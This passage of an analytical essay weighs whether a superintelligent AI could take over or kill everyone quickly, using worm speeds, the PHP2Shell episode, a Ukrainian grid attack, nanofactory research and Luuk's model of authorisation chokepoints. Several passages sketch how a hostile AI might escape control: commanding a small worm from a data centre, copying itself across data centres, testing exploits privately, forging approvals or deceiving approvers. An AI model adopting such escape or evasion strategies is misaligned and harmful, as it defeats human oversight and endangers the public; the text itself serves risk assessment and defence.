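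Running many copies of an AI helps when the work can be divided. A thousand copies can examine a thousand programs for security flaws, or hold a thousand telephone conversations at once. They help much less when each step depends on the result of the last. In a negotiation, nobody can properly work out the fifth offer until the other side has answered the fourth. Long proofs and complicated plans are often like this too, although copies can explore alternative routes.

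Computer scientists describe the limit with a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among N workers, and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Suppose a problem needs 100 hours of human thought, and 90 of those hours can be split among copies of an AI. A thousand copies at human speed would finish in just over ten hours, and a million copies would save only about five more minutes. A single AI that thinks 20 times faster than a person would finish in five hours, because it also speeds up the ten hours that can't be split. A thousand such AIs would need about half an hour.

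In Bostrom's comparison of components, the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using a great many of them at once. But in less than a second it can complete little more than a hundred operations in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. Many important algorithms are hard to split into parts that can run at the same time, so Bostrom puts component speed first in his list of digital advantages. The list also includes copying. Every hour, a billion copies of an AI could share everything they had learned, though Bostrom notes that they would have to store their memories in a compatible form. Copies with the same goal would also avoid many of the disagreements that slow down groups of people.

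Bostrom does not think the two kinds of advantage would stay separate for long. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same online reading group as the guides quoted earlier, explains that different forms of superintelligence are especially good at different tasks, but each could eventually produce the others. For example, a large group of copies might design a faster chip, though they would then have to wait for somebody to make it.

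### Waiting for the world

Thinking faster does not make anything else happen faster, and this is the main objection to the idea that faster thinking makes an AI unstoppable. A person on the telephone takes as long as ever to answer. Bacteria divide at their own rate, and machinery moves at the speed its motors allow. Moving a robot arm 100 times faster takes 10,000 times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of the speed. An AI that has to learn from physical tests must also wait for their results (the experimental bottleneck). Amodei accepts the point in his definition of powerful AI, where he says that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit it.

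The effect on a plan is easy to calculate:

total time = (human thinking time / speed ratio) + waiting time

Suppose a plan needs 100 hours of human thought and 100 hours of waiting for deliveries, replies and test results. A person would take 200 hours. An AI that thinks 20 times faster would take 105 hours, and one that thinks ten million times faster would take 100. The disagreement about thinking speed therefore changes the total time for this plan by only five hours. It would matter much more for a plan that was nearly all thought.

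A model that can write 50 words a second may still need most of an hour to finish a task on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives results from OSWorld 2.0, a test in which an AI carries out tasks in ordinary software. In OpenAI's simulations of the delays involved, the model took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 per cent, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 per cent. These figures include no human times, so they do not show whether a person would be slower.

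An AI could still use the time it spends waiting. It could plan a response to each likely result, so that it could act as soon as the result arrived. It could look for mistakes in its plan, or for a version that needed fewer deliveries and tests. Such a version would reduce the waiting time in the formula, which raw speed cannot do. The AI could also work on other tasks while it waited, so one slow telephone call need not delay a thousand others.

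OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, but with the Ultrafast service they can get through several rounds in a working day. The claim comes from an announcement promoting the service and includes no measurements, though it is plausible where thinking had been a large part of the delay. Going from one round a day to several is a big improvement for a researcher, but smaller than "up to 14 times" might suggest.

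The objection is weakest when the AI is waiting for another computer. A person may take an hour to answer a message, but a server on the other side of the world usually replies in less than a second, day or night.

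## How fast an attack can move through computer networks

The argument from speed is strongest for attacks that stay inside computer networks, where the only delays come from other computers. The best example is the Slammer worm of January 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. Slammer was far too simple to think, but it infected almost every vulnerable computer before anyone began to block it.

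### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm started to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

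Suppose that it began on a single machine and that nothing slowed it down. The time it would have needed to reach 75,000 is easy to work out:

log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2 doublings

16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds

If the worm had kept doubling unhindered, it would have infected that many computers in about two minutes and 18 seconds. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed ten hours.

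The figure for Slammer is a little too low because the worm picked addresses at random, so as it spread, it wasted more and more of its attempts on machines it had already infected. The growth curve that Moore and colleagues used allows for this, and on that curve Slammer would have infected 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines in about two minutes and 45 seconds.

The real worm, Slammer, probably took longer, though gaps in the monitoring make the exact time uncertain. After about three minutes it was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and large parts of the internet had no bandwidth left for more. Its own traffic then slowed its spread, because new copies had to compete with old ones for the same connections and some networks failed under the load.

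The Slammer worm spread faster than Code Red mainly because it didn't have to wait for replies. Code Red had to contact each address and wait for an answer before it could send a copy of itself. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, about as much data as 60 English words, so it could send a full copy in one message and move on to the next address.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise. That was quick by ordinary standards, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) write in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the blocking did nothing to limit the spread, because even the earliest of it began long after the worm had infected almost everything it could. They saw "no conceivable way" for system administrators to respond to threats this fast, and called for automatic defences.

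Still, there had been plenty of time to prevent the attack. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a fix before the flaw became public. Nobody had installed the fix on the 75,000 machines.

Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, disabled part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and disrupted the terminals that emergency call handlers in Bellevue, Washington, used to enter data. Moore and colleagues thought that a worm with a malicious payload would probably have done far more harm, and that a better-designed worm could have stopped transmitting after ten minutes. People would then have needed hours or days to work out what had happened, and might never have found many of the infected machines. A hostile AI could therefore use a worm like this to prepare for an attack as well as to carry one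 out.

A fast worm does not necessarily infect many machines. Code Red was far slower than Slammer but infected nearly five times as many computers, because more of them had the flaw it used. An AI that wanted to take over most of the world's computers would need to exploit many different flaws, or one in software that nearly everyone runs.

### Why a large AI model cannot spread like Slammer

An AI that tried to spread by copying itself would have much more to move. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. That is about 2.5 billion times the size of the message that carried Slammer. Over a 10-gigabit link, the kind of connection found in a data centre, one copy takes:

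8,000,000,000,000 bits / 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

Each copy would take a little over 13 minutes to make. If every copy made another at the same rate, there would be 75,000 in about three and a half hours, which is slow for a worm but leaves people little time to respond. Over a slower connection of 100 megabits a second, each copy would take 22 hours, and reaching 75,000 would take 15 days.

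Copying the files is also easier than running the model, because each copy needs suitable hardware to run at a useful speed. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them to fit. Running 75,000 separate copies would take nearly a million chips.

An ordinary office computer could run the model from its hard drive, but very slowly. A fast drive can read about five gigabytes a second, so reading the whole model would take 200 seconds. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If that part were a twentieth, the computer would still need ten seconds per token, which is about four and a half words a minute. An AI that escaped onto stolen office computers and ran this way would think more slowly than the people looking for it.

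There are ways round this. Developers can make smaller models that run on cheaper machines, although these are usually less capable. More importantly, a large model would not need to copy itself. It could stay in its data centre and write a small worm, which might spread as fast as Slammer, then control the infected machines with short messages. The attack would combine the speed of a small program with the intelligence of a large one, but the AI would still depend on the data centre. If people found the right building and cut the power, the worm would remain on the infected machines but receive no further instructions. A careful AI would probably put copies of itself in several data centres first, which would add to its preparation time.

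### How fast AI-run break-ins are now

Worms like Slammer do the same thing to every machine. Breaking into a particular organisation usually takes longer, because attackers have to learn how its systems work and adapt to what they find. Until recently, skilled people had to do most of this themselves.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes cyberattacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. The company blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, which had manipulated Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, into carrying out the attacks. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from studying the targets to gathering data to steal, according to SecureWorld's news article *Anthropic* (2025).

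That share limits how much faster the campaign could have been. Suppose the percentages measure how long the work would have taken people. By Amdahl's law, if people still did the remaining 10 to 20 per cent at their own pace, even an infinitely fast AI could have made the whole campaign only five to ten times faster than people working alone. A hostile AI acting alone would not face this limit, because it would not have to wait for people. But it would have to do the last 10 to 20 per cent itself, and that may include the hardest decisions.

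### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, people had a chance to see how attackers with AI tools would handle a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. The flaw could let a stranger run programs on a server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme and reported the flaw twelve days later. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. PHP's developers had seen the first signs of it in 2024, but they had found no way to exploit it and could not agree on how to fix it.

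The Foundation took 71 days, from 11 August to 21 October, to prepare and release a fix for this flaw and a related one, which together became known as PHP2Shell. Meanwhile, its staff quietly arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fix first. Word leaked on 20 October, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before everyone else could install the fix.

Some attackers had started before the flaws were disclosed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. Somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by CrowdSec, a company that sells protection for web servers, reports that the company's software blocked an attempt at 10:37 UTC on 21 October. The official records of the flaws appeared nearly three hours later,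 and the fix came 26 minutes after that.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell rose very quickly after it was announced. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, gives figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The count reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands after two hours, and millions by early the next day. Researchers at one security startup built a working attack in less than a day.

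Most of these attempts failed. By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but only on decoy servers set up to be easy to attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber security agency, said that officials had expected "a much faster track of the attackers". The flaws were real, but an attack that worked on one server often failed on another with a different setup.

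The more successful attackers chose their targets carefully. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributed to a Chinese group. The group narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, to 240 and broke into 24 of them. Most of these break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fix came out. Dream found that the group had installed Claude Code and used two Chinese AI systems, but this does not show how much of the work the AI did. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 30 October no WordPress site was known to have been broken into, although more than 22.6 million systems were potentially vulnerable.

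Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the outcome partly to the secrecy before the release and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Automatic protection also helped some sites. CrowdSec had a filter in place 24 minutes before it blocked that first attempt.

The defence also did some damage. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Japanese banks and airlines also suspended some services. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

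The emergency is reassuring about the attackers of 2026, but less so about a hostile AI. The defenders had 71 days because the people who found the flaws told them. An AI that found such a flaw and planned to use it would tell nobody, and it could test its attack in private on many kinds of server before attacking a real one. The defenders would start work only after they noticed the first break-ins. But the attack was hard to make reliable, even with good AI tools. By 26 October the security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased version that its head called "production-grade" and said worked on several standard setups, SC Media UK reported. A hostile AI could probably build one too, but even inside computer networks it would have to find out what works by trying it. These tests are much faster than laboratory tests, but they still take time, and defenders may notice the failed ones.

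### From the network to the power station

Taking over a computer harms people physically only if the computer controls something that matters to them. For example, an attacker who takes over a computer that runs a power grid can cut off electricity.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to more than 225,000 customers of three power distribution companies in Ukraine. They used genuine login details to operate circuit breakers remotely, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems. The attackers also wiped data from the companies' computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

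The attack hit at least 27 substations, but the companies restored power within a few hours, according to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack*. They sent people to get the substations back to normal manually, on site, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. The damage to the companies' control systems lasted much longer than the blackout. Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016) quotes a US statement from the following year that all three companies were still running "under constrained operations".

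The attackers spent months preparing inside the networks before they cut the power, and the response took hours. Faster thinking by the attackers might have shortened the preparation a great deal, because much of it consisted of studying the systems and working out how to use them. It would have made little difference to the length of the blackout, which depended on how quickly engineers could drive to a substation and work the equipment by hand.

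An AI could also attack many more companies at once. A human team that needed months to prepare attacks on three companies could not easily prepare attacks on a thousand, but thousands of copies of an AI could each study a different one. A blackout across several countries on the same day is therefore a much more realistic threat from an AI than from a group of people.

But repairs can also happen in many places at once, because each company has its own engineers, who can go to their substations whether or not the company next door is in trouble. To keep the power off for weeks, an AI would have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace, or stop the engineers from doing their jobs. It would have a better chance where companies had removed their manual controls or dismissed the people who knew how to use them. It might also succeed if the blackout was so wide that the engineers had no fuel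 or working telephones.

The evidence for the part of premise 1 about acting within computer systems is very strong when one small program works on every target, as Slammer did. It is weaker when each target needs a different approach, although AI is speeding up such attacks too. A defence that relied on a person to notice the attack and decide what to do would often be too late to stop the spread. Automatic safeguards, or an emergency shutdown of parts of the internet, might do better.

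Premise 2 makes a stronger claim, that the AI could kill or disable everyone in hours or days. A wide enough attack on power and communications could disable a lot of people in the sense that they could no longer organise a defence. But the Ukrainian customers lost power for a few hours, and most of them could still walk, talk to their neighbours and light a fire. A long blackout would kill people through cold, lack of clean water and the failure of hospitals, but over days and weeks rather than minutes. To kill nearly everyone faster than that, an AI would need weapons. Nuclear weapons are the obvious existing candidate, but access to a power company's network would not let an AI launch them.

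## Whether an AI could quickly invent a weapon that kills everyone

An AI that could not get at existing weapons might invent one. Yudkowsky described the best-known version of this idea in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. In his scenario, a superintelligence gets an unwitting person to help make a microscopic factory. The factory builds machines the size of bacteria, which run on sunlight and make copies of themselves out of air. These spread around the world, enter people's bodies unnoticed and all strike at a set time. In a passage quoted in the critical reply *Contra EY*, Yudkowsky wrote that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

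### Before the last second

The attack takes only a second, but the AI first has to design the machines, get the first ones made, find out whether they work, and wait while they multiply and spread. People would be alive throughout this preparation, with at least some chance of noticing it.

The multiplying alone would take a while. To get from a single machine to one for each of eight billion people takes:

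log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 doublings

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that machines like those the engineer Eric Drexler designed on paper could double their numbers every hour. At that rate, 33 doublings would take about a day and a half. At one doubling a day, which is slower than some algae multiply, they would take about a month. The machines would also have to drift to wherever people live. Designing and testing them could take far longer, and critics' objections are mostly about this stage.

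Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. Likewise, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This makes the general claim hard to refute, because disproving one scenario doesn't rule out the others. But the scenario is a lower bound only if it would work. If nobody could build these machines in a reasonable time, it is only a guess about what a superintelligence might do.

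The machines are also meant to replace human industry. Yudkowsky has rejected suggestions to use a pandemic as the example instead, because an AI that killed people with a disease would still need somebody to keep its computers running.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely much less on such machines in the book. Their best guess is still that a superintelligence could develop them, because the problem "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and they do not expect the testing to take very long. But they say this guess is not critical to their argument. The takeover story in the middle of the book does not depend on it, although tiny molecular machines appear in the story's ending. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe those technologies as speculative and as their best guess at what physics allows.

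That retreat doesn't affect the weaker conclusion of the argument from speed, because an AI could win slowly and with ordinary tools. The strong conclusion, that everyone would be dead within hours, is harder to defend without a weapon of roughly this kind.

### Building with single atoms

Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) explored what people could make if they could put each atom where they wanted it. Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to making Lego models by shaking a bag of bricks. In mechanosynthesis, a tool instead pushes atoms or small molecules into position and bonds them there. Enthusiasts hoped this would lead to a nanofactory, a tiny factory that could build almost anything, including another nanofactory.

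In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal looked into how far the research had got. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They chose diamond and similar materials because these are very stiff and strong. They planned to place a few atoms, then assemble complicated structures, then run many tools at once and finally build a factory. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030.

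Even the first step was hard. One of the project's papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small has to carry the pair by bonding to it, because it cannot grip and release. It then has to bond the pair to the surface and pull away, breaking its own bond with the pair rather than the pair's bond with the surface. The simulated tool usually pulled the carbon back off the surface. A version with germanium atoms at its tip failed four times in five, and a version with silicon atoms failed every time. The researchers thought one success in five was good enough for a proof of concept. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also predicted that two of these tools would stick together if they met.

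Only one experimental team joined the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months it had a few blurred images of a diamond surface, so it gave up on diamond and moved to silicon, where it built a tiny mechanical switch. Nobody can check whether an atom has landed in the right place without a clear picture of the surface. Moriarty told titotal that the microscope's tip caused much of the trouble. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back.

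None of the calculations about the tool had predicted this difficulty, which is the most useful part of the story for judging what an AI could do by thought alone. A superintelligence might have predicted it, since other people had struggled with diamond before. But it would run into many such problems, including some that no one had encountered before.

titotal judged the field more or less dead, and guessed that at the current pace a nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it ever came.

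### Eighteen carbon atoms

Research in the field has since resumed. In December 2025 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, presented a new method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and makes an image from the tiny electric current between them. The new method reverses this arrangement, using tall molecules on a surface as the tips and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms, which it can leave on the chip.

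Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report that they placed a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen spot in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. This is close to what the simulated tool was supposed to do, and both tools hold the carbon with a germanium atom. The largest pattern they made was an X of nine pairs. They also made a chain of four atoms by adding a second pair to one already on the chip. Their success rate fell to 84 per cent on the hardest step, finishing a second chain right beside the first.

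Cowie and colleagues first had to cover the chip with hydrogen, then remove two hydrogen atoms wherever they wanted carbon to stick. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues used the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind only 54 per cent of the time, and they could aim for a particular arrangement for only about five steps in a row.

All this is still a very long way from a machine that copies itself. The carbon work took place at about −269 °C in an extremely good vacuum, on silicon rather than diamond, and each pair of atoms needed a fresh molecule. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* material, one design for a molecular robot arm needs 2,596 atoms. If somebody built an arm of that size out of carbon pairs, it would take about 1,300 placements. At 93 per cent each, the chance of getting every one right would be:

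0.93^1,300 ≈ 10⁻⁴¹

For even odds of success, the tool could fail only about once in 1,900 placements. This assumes that nobody corrects mistakes, which is a little too pessimistic, because Blue and colleagues could already pick up some stray silicon atoms. But an arm can't make anything without parts, energy and something to control it.

The new results are evidence against the view that placing carbon atoms is a permanent obstacle. This first step took roughly two decades from the start of the Nanofactory Collaboration. For much of that time, hardly anyone was doing experiments.

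### Whether a superintelligence would need so long

One commenter on titotal's critique replied that a small human team's failure to build something is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could build. The commenter thought the right question was whether a million superintelligences could build it within a few years, and guessed a 50 per cent chance, roughly, for some very powerful kind of nanofactory but only about 5 per cent for one made of diamond-like material.

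titotal did not think that a million superintelligences could do it in a year with the resources available on Earth. An AI that relied on people in laboratories would have to work at their pace. To avoid that, it would need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would first have to build. The commenter thought that this might take less than a year if the AIs had an obedient country working for them. They might well, but AIs with an obedient country have already done a good part of the taking over. titotal's point was that the machines matter to the argument only if an AI can invent them before it wins.

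Yudkowsky and Soares's better argument that such machines are possible is that nature is full of them. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they copy themselves. They contain ribosomes, which build proteins according to genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers could do better than evolution, which has to proceed by small changes that are each useful at the time. They point out that freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules, because a partly formed wheel is useless.

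The existence of algae is good evidence that self-replicating machines are possible. This argument was also accepted by titotal, who gave better than 95 per cent odds that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible. But algae do not kill everyone, and their existence doesn't show how long it would take to design a machine that could. Evolution took billions of years to produce algae. An intelligent designer would presumably be much faster, but the time it would need is still very uncertain.

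Hardly anyone has tried to narrow this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but not about how hard particular inventions would be. It proposes that researchers pick one technology, make definite assumptions about how many AIs are working on it and how fast, and then estimate how long it would take. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, a study by Damon Binder, which found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its solar power in a matter of weeks. Nobody seems to have done the same for nanofactories, so there isn't enough evidence to say confidently whether an AI could invent them quickly.

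*Contra EY* mainly objects that Yudkowsky's AI seems to need no trial and error. The Wright brothers took four years to build an aeroplane that worked, and another 23 years passed before anyone mass-produced one. Messenger RNA vaccines were first mass-produced 36 years after the molecule was first synthesised. Based on this history, *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before robots could replace people in its supply chains.

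These decades are a poor guide to how long an AI would have to wait for tests, because in many of those years few people were working on the problem or willing to pay for it. *Contra EY* also mentions that Moderna made its first batch of a Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The same technology had taken 36 years when people started out knowing much less. A superintelligence would start with everything people have published, but that doesn't include a working design for a nanofactory.

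Yudkowsky's essay argues that people will probably fail to make superintelligence safe, because they must get it right on the first dangerous attempt and difficult engineering seldom works the first time. A hostile AI would have a similar difficulty, because its first attack might also fail and could expose it. It could reduce this risk by testing its weapon in secret beforehand, but this trial and error would take more time.

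### How far thought can replace tests

Yudkowsky and Soares address the experimental bottleneck in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the book's online material. They grant that very fast thinkers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

But they think that a clever AI could shorten the wait. It might find the answer in old data, invent a quicker test, or run many rough tests side by side. It could also test several questions in one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards, since the extra thinking would take it little effort. And if it had ten plausible guesses, it might design a device that worked whichever was true.

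The main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and finished two years early. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This shows that people can widen a bottleneck, but the project still took 13 years. A team that had started with the final methods might have done most of the work in two years. An AI could probably have thought of some of those methods sooner, but someone would still have had to build and test the machines.

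Blue and colleagues' experiments with silicon are a smaller but more closely related example. Before the tests, they calculated the energy needed to break each bond. For the germanium tool, they calculated 5.213 electronvolts for the bond between the carbon and the tool, and 5.184 for the bond between the carbon and the chip. These values were too close to predict which bond would break, and in the tests the tool left its carbon on the chip about half the time.

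They then swapped the germanium atom for carbon, which raised the strength of the first bond to 5.488 electronvolts, and gave the tool shorter legs. They expected the new tool to keep its carbon and pull a silicon atom out of the chip, and it did so in all 163 attempts. Theory was enough to predict the outcome only when the gap between the bond strengths was wide. A superintelligence could do better calculations and would need fewer tests. But it could not solve the equations exactly for large groups of atoms, because the computation required grows too quickly with the number of particles, so some outcomes would still be too close to predict.

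### Luuk's chain of conditions

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has put the objection in a general form that applies to any invention. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out what has to happen for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe quickly, meaning within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. Somebody creates a superintelligence.
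2. It already knows enough to cause the catastrophe, or it is missing something.
3. If it is missing something, it finds out quickly.
4. It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something dangerous enough.
5. Its knowledge and control together are enough to cause the catastrophe.
6. It goes ahead quickly.

Luuk assumes the last condition for the sake of argument and disputes the third. An AI that has to invent something physical must wait for tests, so Luuk expects major breakthroughs to take months or years. In drug research, for example, chemists estimate that about 10³³ molecules might make drugs. Making one takes days or weeks, testing whether it is poisonous takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. The comparison exaggerates the delay for a weapon, because researchers spend much of that time making sure a drug is safe.

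### How much intelligence speeds up a search

Luuk's model has two searchers with the same list of ideas, which they test one at a time. The more intelligent one finds the next idea that works M times as fast, on average:

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

Here r is the fraction of ideas on the list that would work. A searcher's intelligence, b, is the chance that it goes straight to the best idea available. Otherwise it picks an idea at random, which works with probability r. The more intelligent searcher has b₁ and the less intelligent one b₂. Every test takes the same time for both.

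Suppose that b₁ is 0.9, b₂ is 0.1, and one idea in ten works.

more intelligent searcher: 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.91

less intelligent searcher: 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

M = 0.91 / 0.19 ≈ 4.8

If each test takes a month, the less intelligent searcher needs a little over five months on average to find something that works, and the more intelligent one needs about 33 days. Even a perfect searcher would need a month. Luuk's model assumes that choosing an idea takes no time, which gives the AI unlimited thinking speed, so the 10,000-fold speed advantage that *If Anyone Builds It* mentions would make no difference.

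If every idea works, M is 1 and intelligence doesn't help. As good ideas get rarer, M rises towards b₁ / b₂, which is 9 in this example. Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast catastrophe, because a superintelligence has a big advantage only when most ideas fail, and those are the problems where somebody has to run tests to find out which ideas work.

The ceiling of 9 comes from setting b₂ at 0.1, not from any fact about superintelligence. If people went straight to the best idea only once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling would be 900. Nobody knows the right figure, and it surely differs between problems. Luuk's argument for a minimum time is stronger. If an invention depends on nine discoveries, each of which needs the one before, then no amount of intelligence can make it take less time than nine tests run one after another.

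### The simulated searchers

Luuk also ran simulations in which a searcher worked through 100 possible discoveries, some of which could be made only after others. In the four versions below, the searcher began with a tenth of the discoveries already made, and there were nine useless ideas for every possible discovery. A test took one unit of time in the digital versions and 100 in the physical ones. In two versions, ten discoveries were behind chokepoints, where the searcher had to wait for authorisation. The wait made a digital test 20 times as long and a physical test five times as long.

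| Average time to finish | Perfect searcher | Superintelligence (b = 0.9) | Ordinary searcher (b = 0.1) | Superintelligence's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 9.4 | 10.5 | 90.3 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with chokepoints | 50.3 | 51.5 | 146 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 902 | 979 | 8,753 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 1,732 | 1,846 | 10,093 | 5.5 times |

The perfect searcher needed 9.4 units of time in the digital version and 902 in the physical one. Most of this difference comes from the decision to make physical tests 100 times as long, not from a discovery about the physical world. In both versions, the searcher needed about as much time as nine tests take. That would be nine days if a physical test took a day, which Luuk would count as fast, or nine months if it took a month. The simulation can't show whether a real weapon would need three successful tests in a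 row or thousands.

Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow down a superintelligence disproportionately, and in relative terms they do. In the digital version, they made the superintelligence take nearly five times as long and the ordinary searcher only 1.6 times as long. A superintelligence wastes little time on bad ideas, so most of its time goes to waiting for permission. But the chokepoints added about 41 units to the superintelligence's time and 56 to the ordinary searcher's, and the superintelligence still finished well ahead.

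Chokepoints roughly doubled how long the superintelligence took in the physical version. For people trying to stop it, the added time matters more than the ratio, because they could use that time to find out what it was doing. A laboratory might, for example, refuse to make an unfamiliar material until two people had separately approved the order. Each such rule would delay the AI further and give someone another chance to ask what the material was for.

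The simulated searchers always wait their turn, but a hostile AI might steal a password, forge an approval or persuade the person in charge. To guard against persuasion, Luuk proposes that no single person should be able to grant the authorisation, so an AI would have to deceive several people through separate channels. This would help, though a superintelligence might deceive them all. Luuk also accepts that these controls fail if an AI can get round them before anyone reacts.

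### What the model leaves out

Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent a better instrument that makes every later test quicker. Luuk replies that the new instrument would itself need testing, but an AI would have to do that only once. Suppose an invention needs 100 tests in a row and each takes a month, for a total of more than eight years. If the AI first spends six months on an instrument that cuts each test to a day, it finishes in less than ten months. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation does not capture this.

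Parallel tests would help too. If an AI had enough laboratories to try every idea on the list at once, it would find one that worked in a single round, even if it couldn't tell beforehand which ideas were promising. Laboratories would then matter more than intelligence, and somebody would have to provide them. Luuk points out that running so many experiments takes money and permissions, which people can refuse. Parallel tests also don't speed up steps that depend on each other, because the AI can't begin the second until it knows the result of the first.

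The model's biggest omission may be that its searchers only choose from a list they are given, since much of what people call intelligence is thinking of something that isn't on the list. A good engineer with a design that needs nine discoveries may find another that needs three, which would cut the minimum in Luuk's physical version from about 900 units to 300. Simulation could remove the need for some physical tests, as Blue and colleagues' calculation about the carbon tool suggests. Each test in the model also gives only a yes or no about one idea, whereas a good experiment can tell a researcher something about hundreds.

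Luuk replies that the perfect searcher already wastes no tests, so extra intelligence would help little. That is right if the list and the number of steps are fixed, but a superintelligence would try to change both.

The experimental bottleneck is real, but nobody knows how much it would slow an AI down. It casts serious doubt on the version of the argument from speed in which a superintelligence invents a new kind of weapon and kills everyone within a week of being switched on. It is a much weaker objection to the version in which an AI spends ten years on the invention and then attacks in a second, as Yudkowsky's machines do. Premise 2 is about how long the attack takes, and a weapon that took years to invent can still kill quickly. But the AI would have to hide its work for all those years, so this version depends more on premise 4.

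### Two ways round the bottleneck

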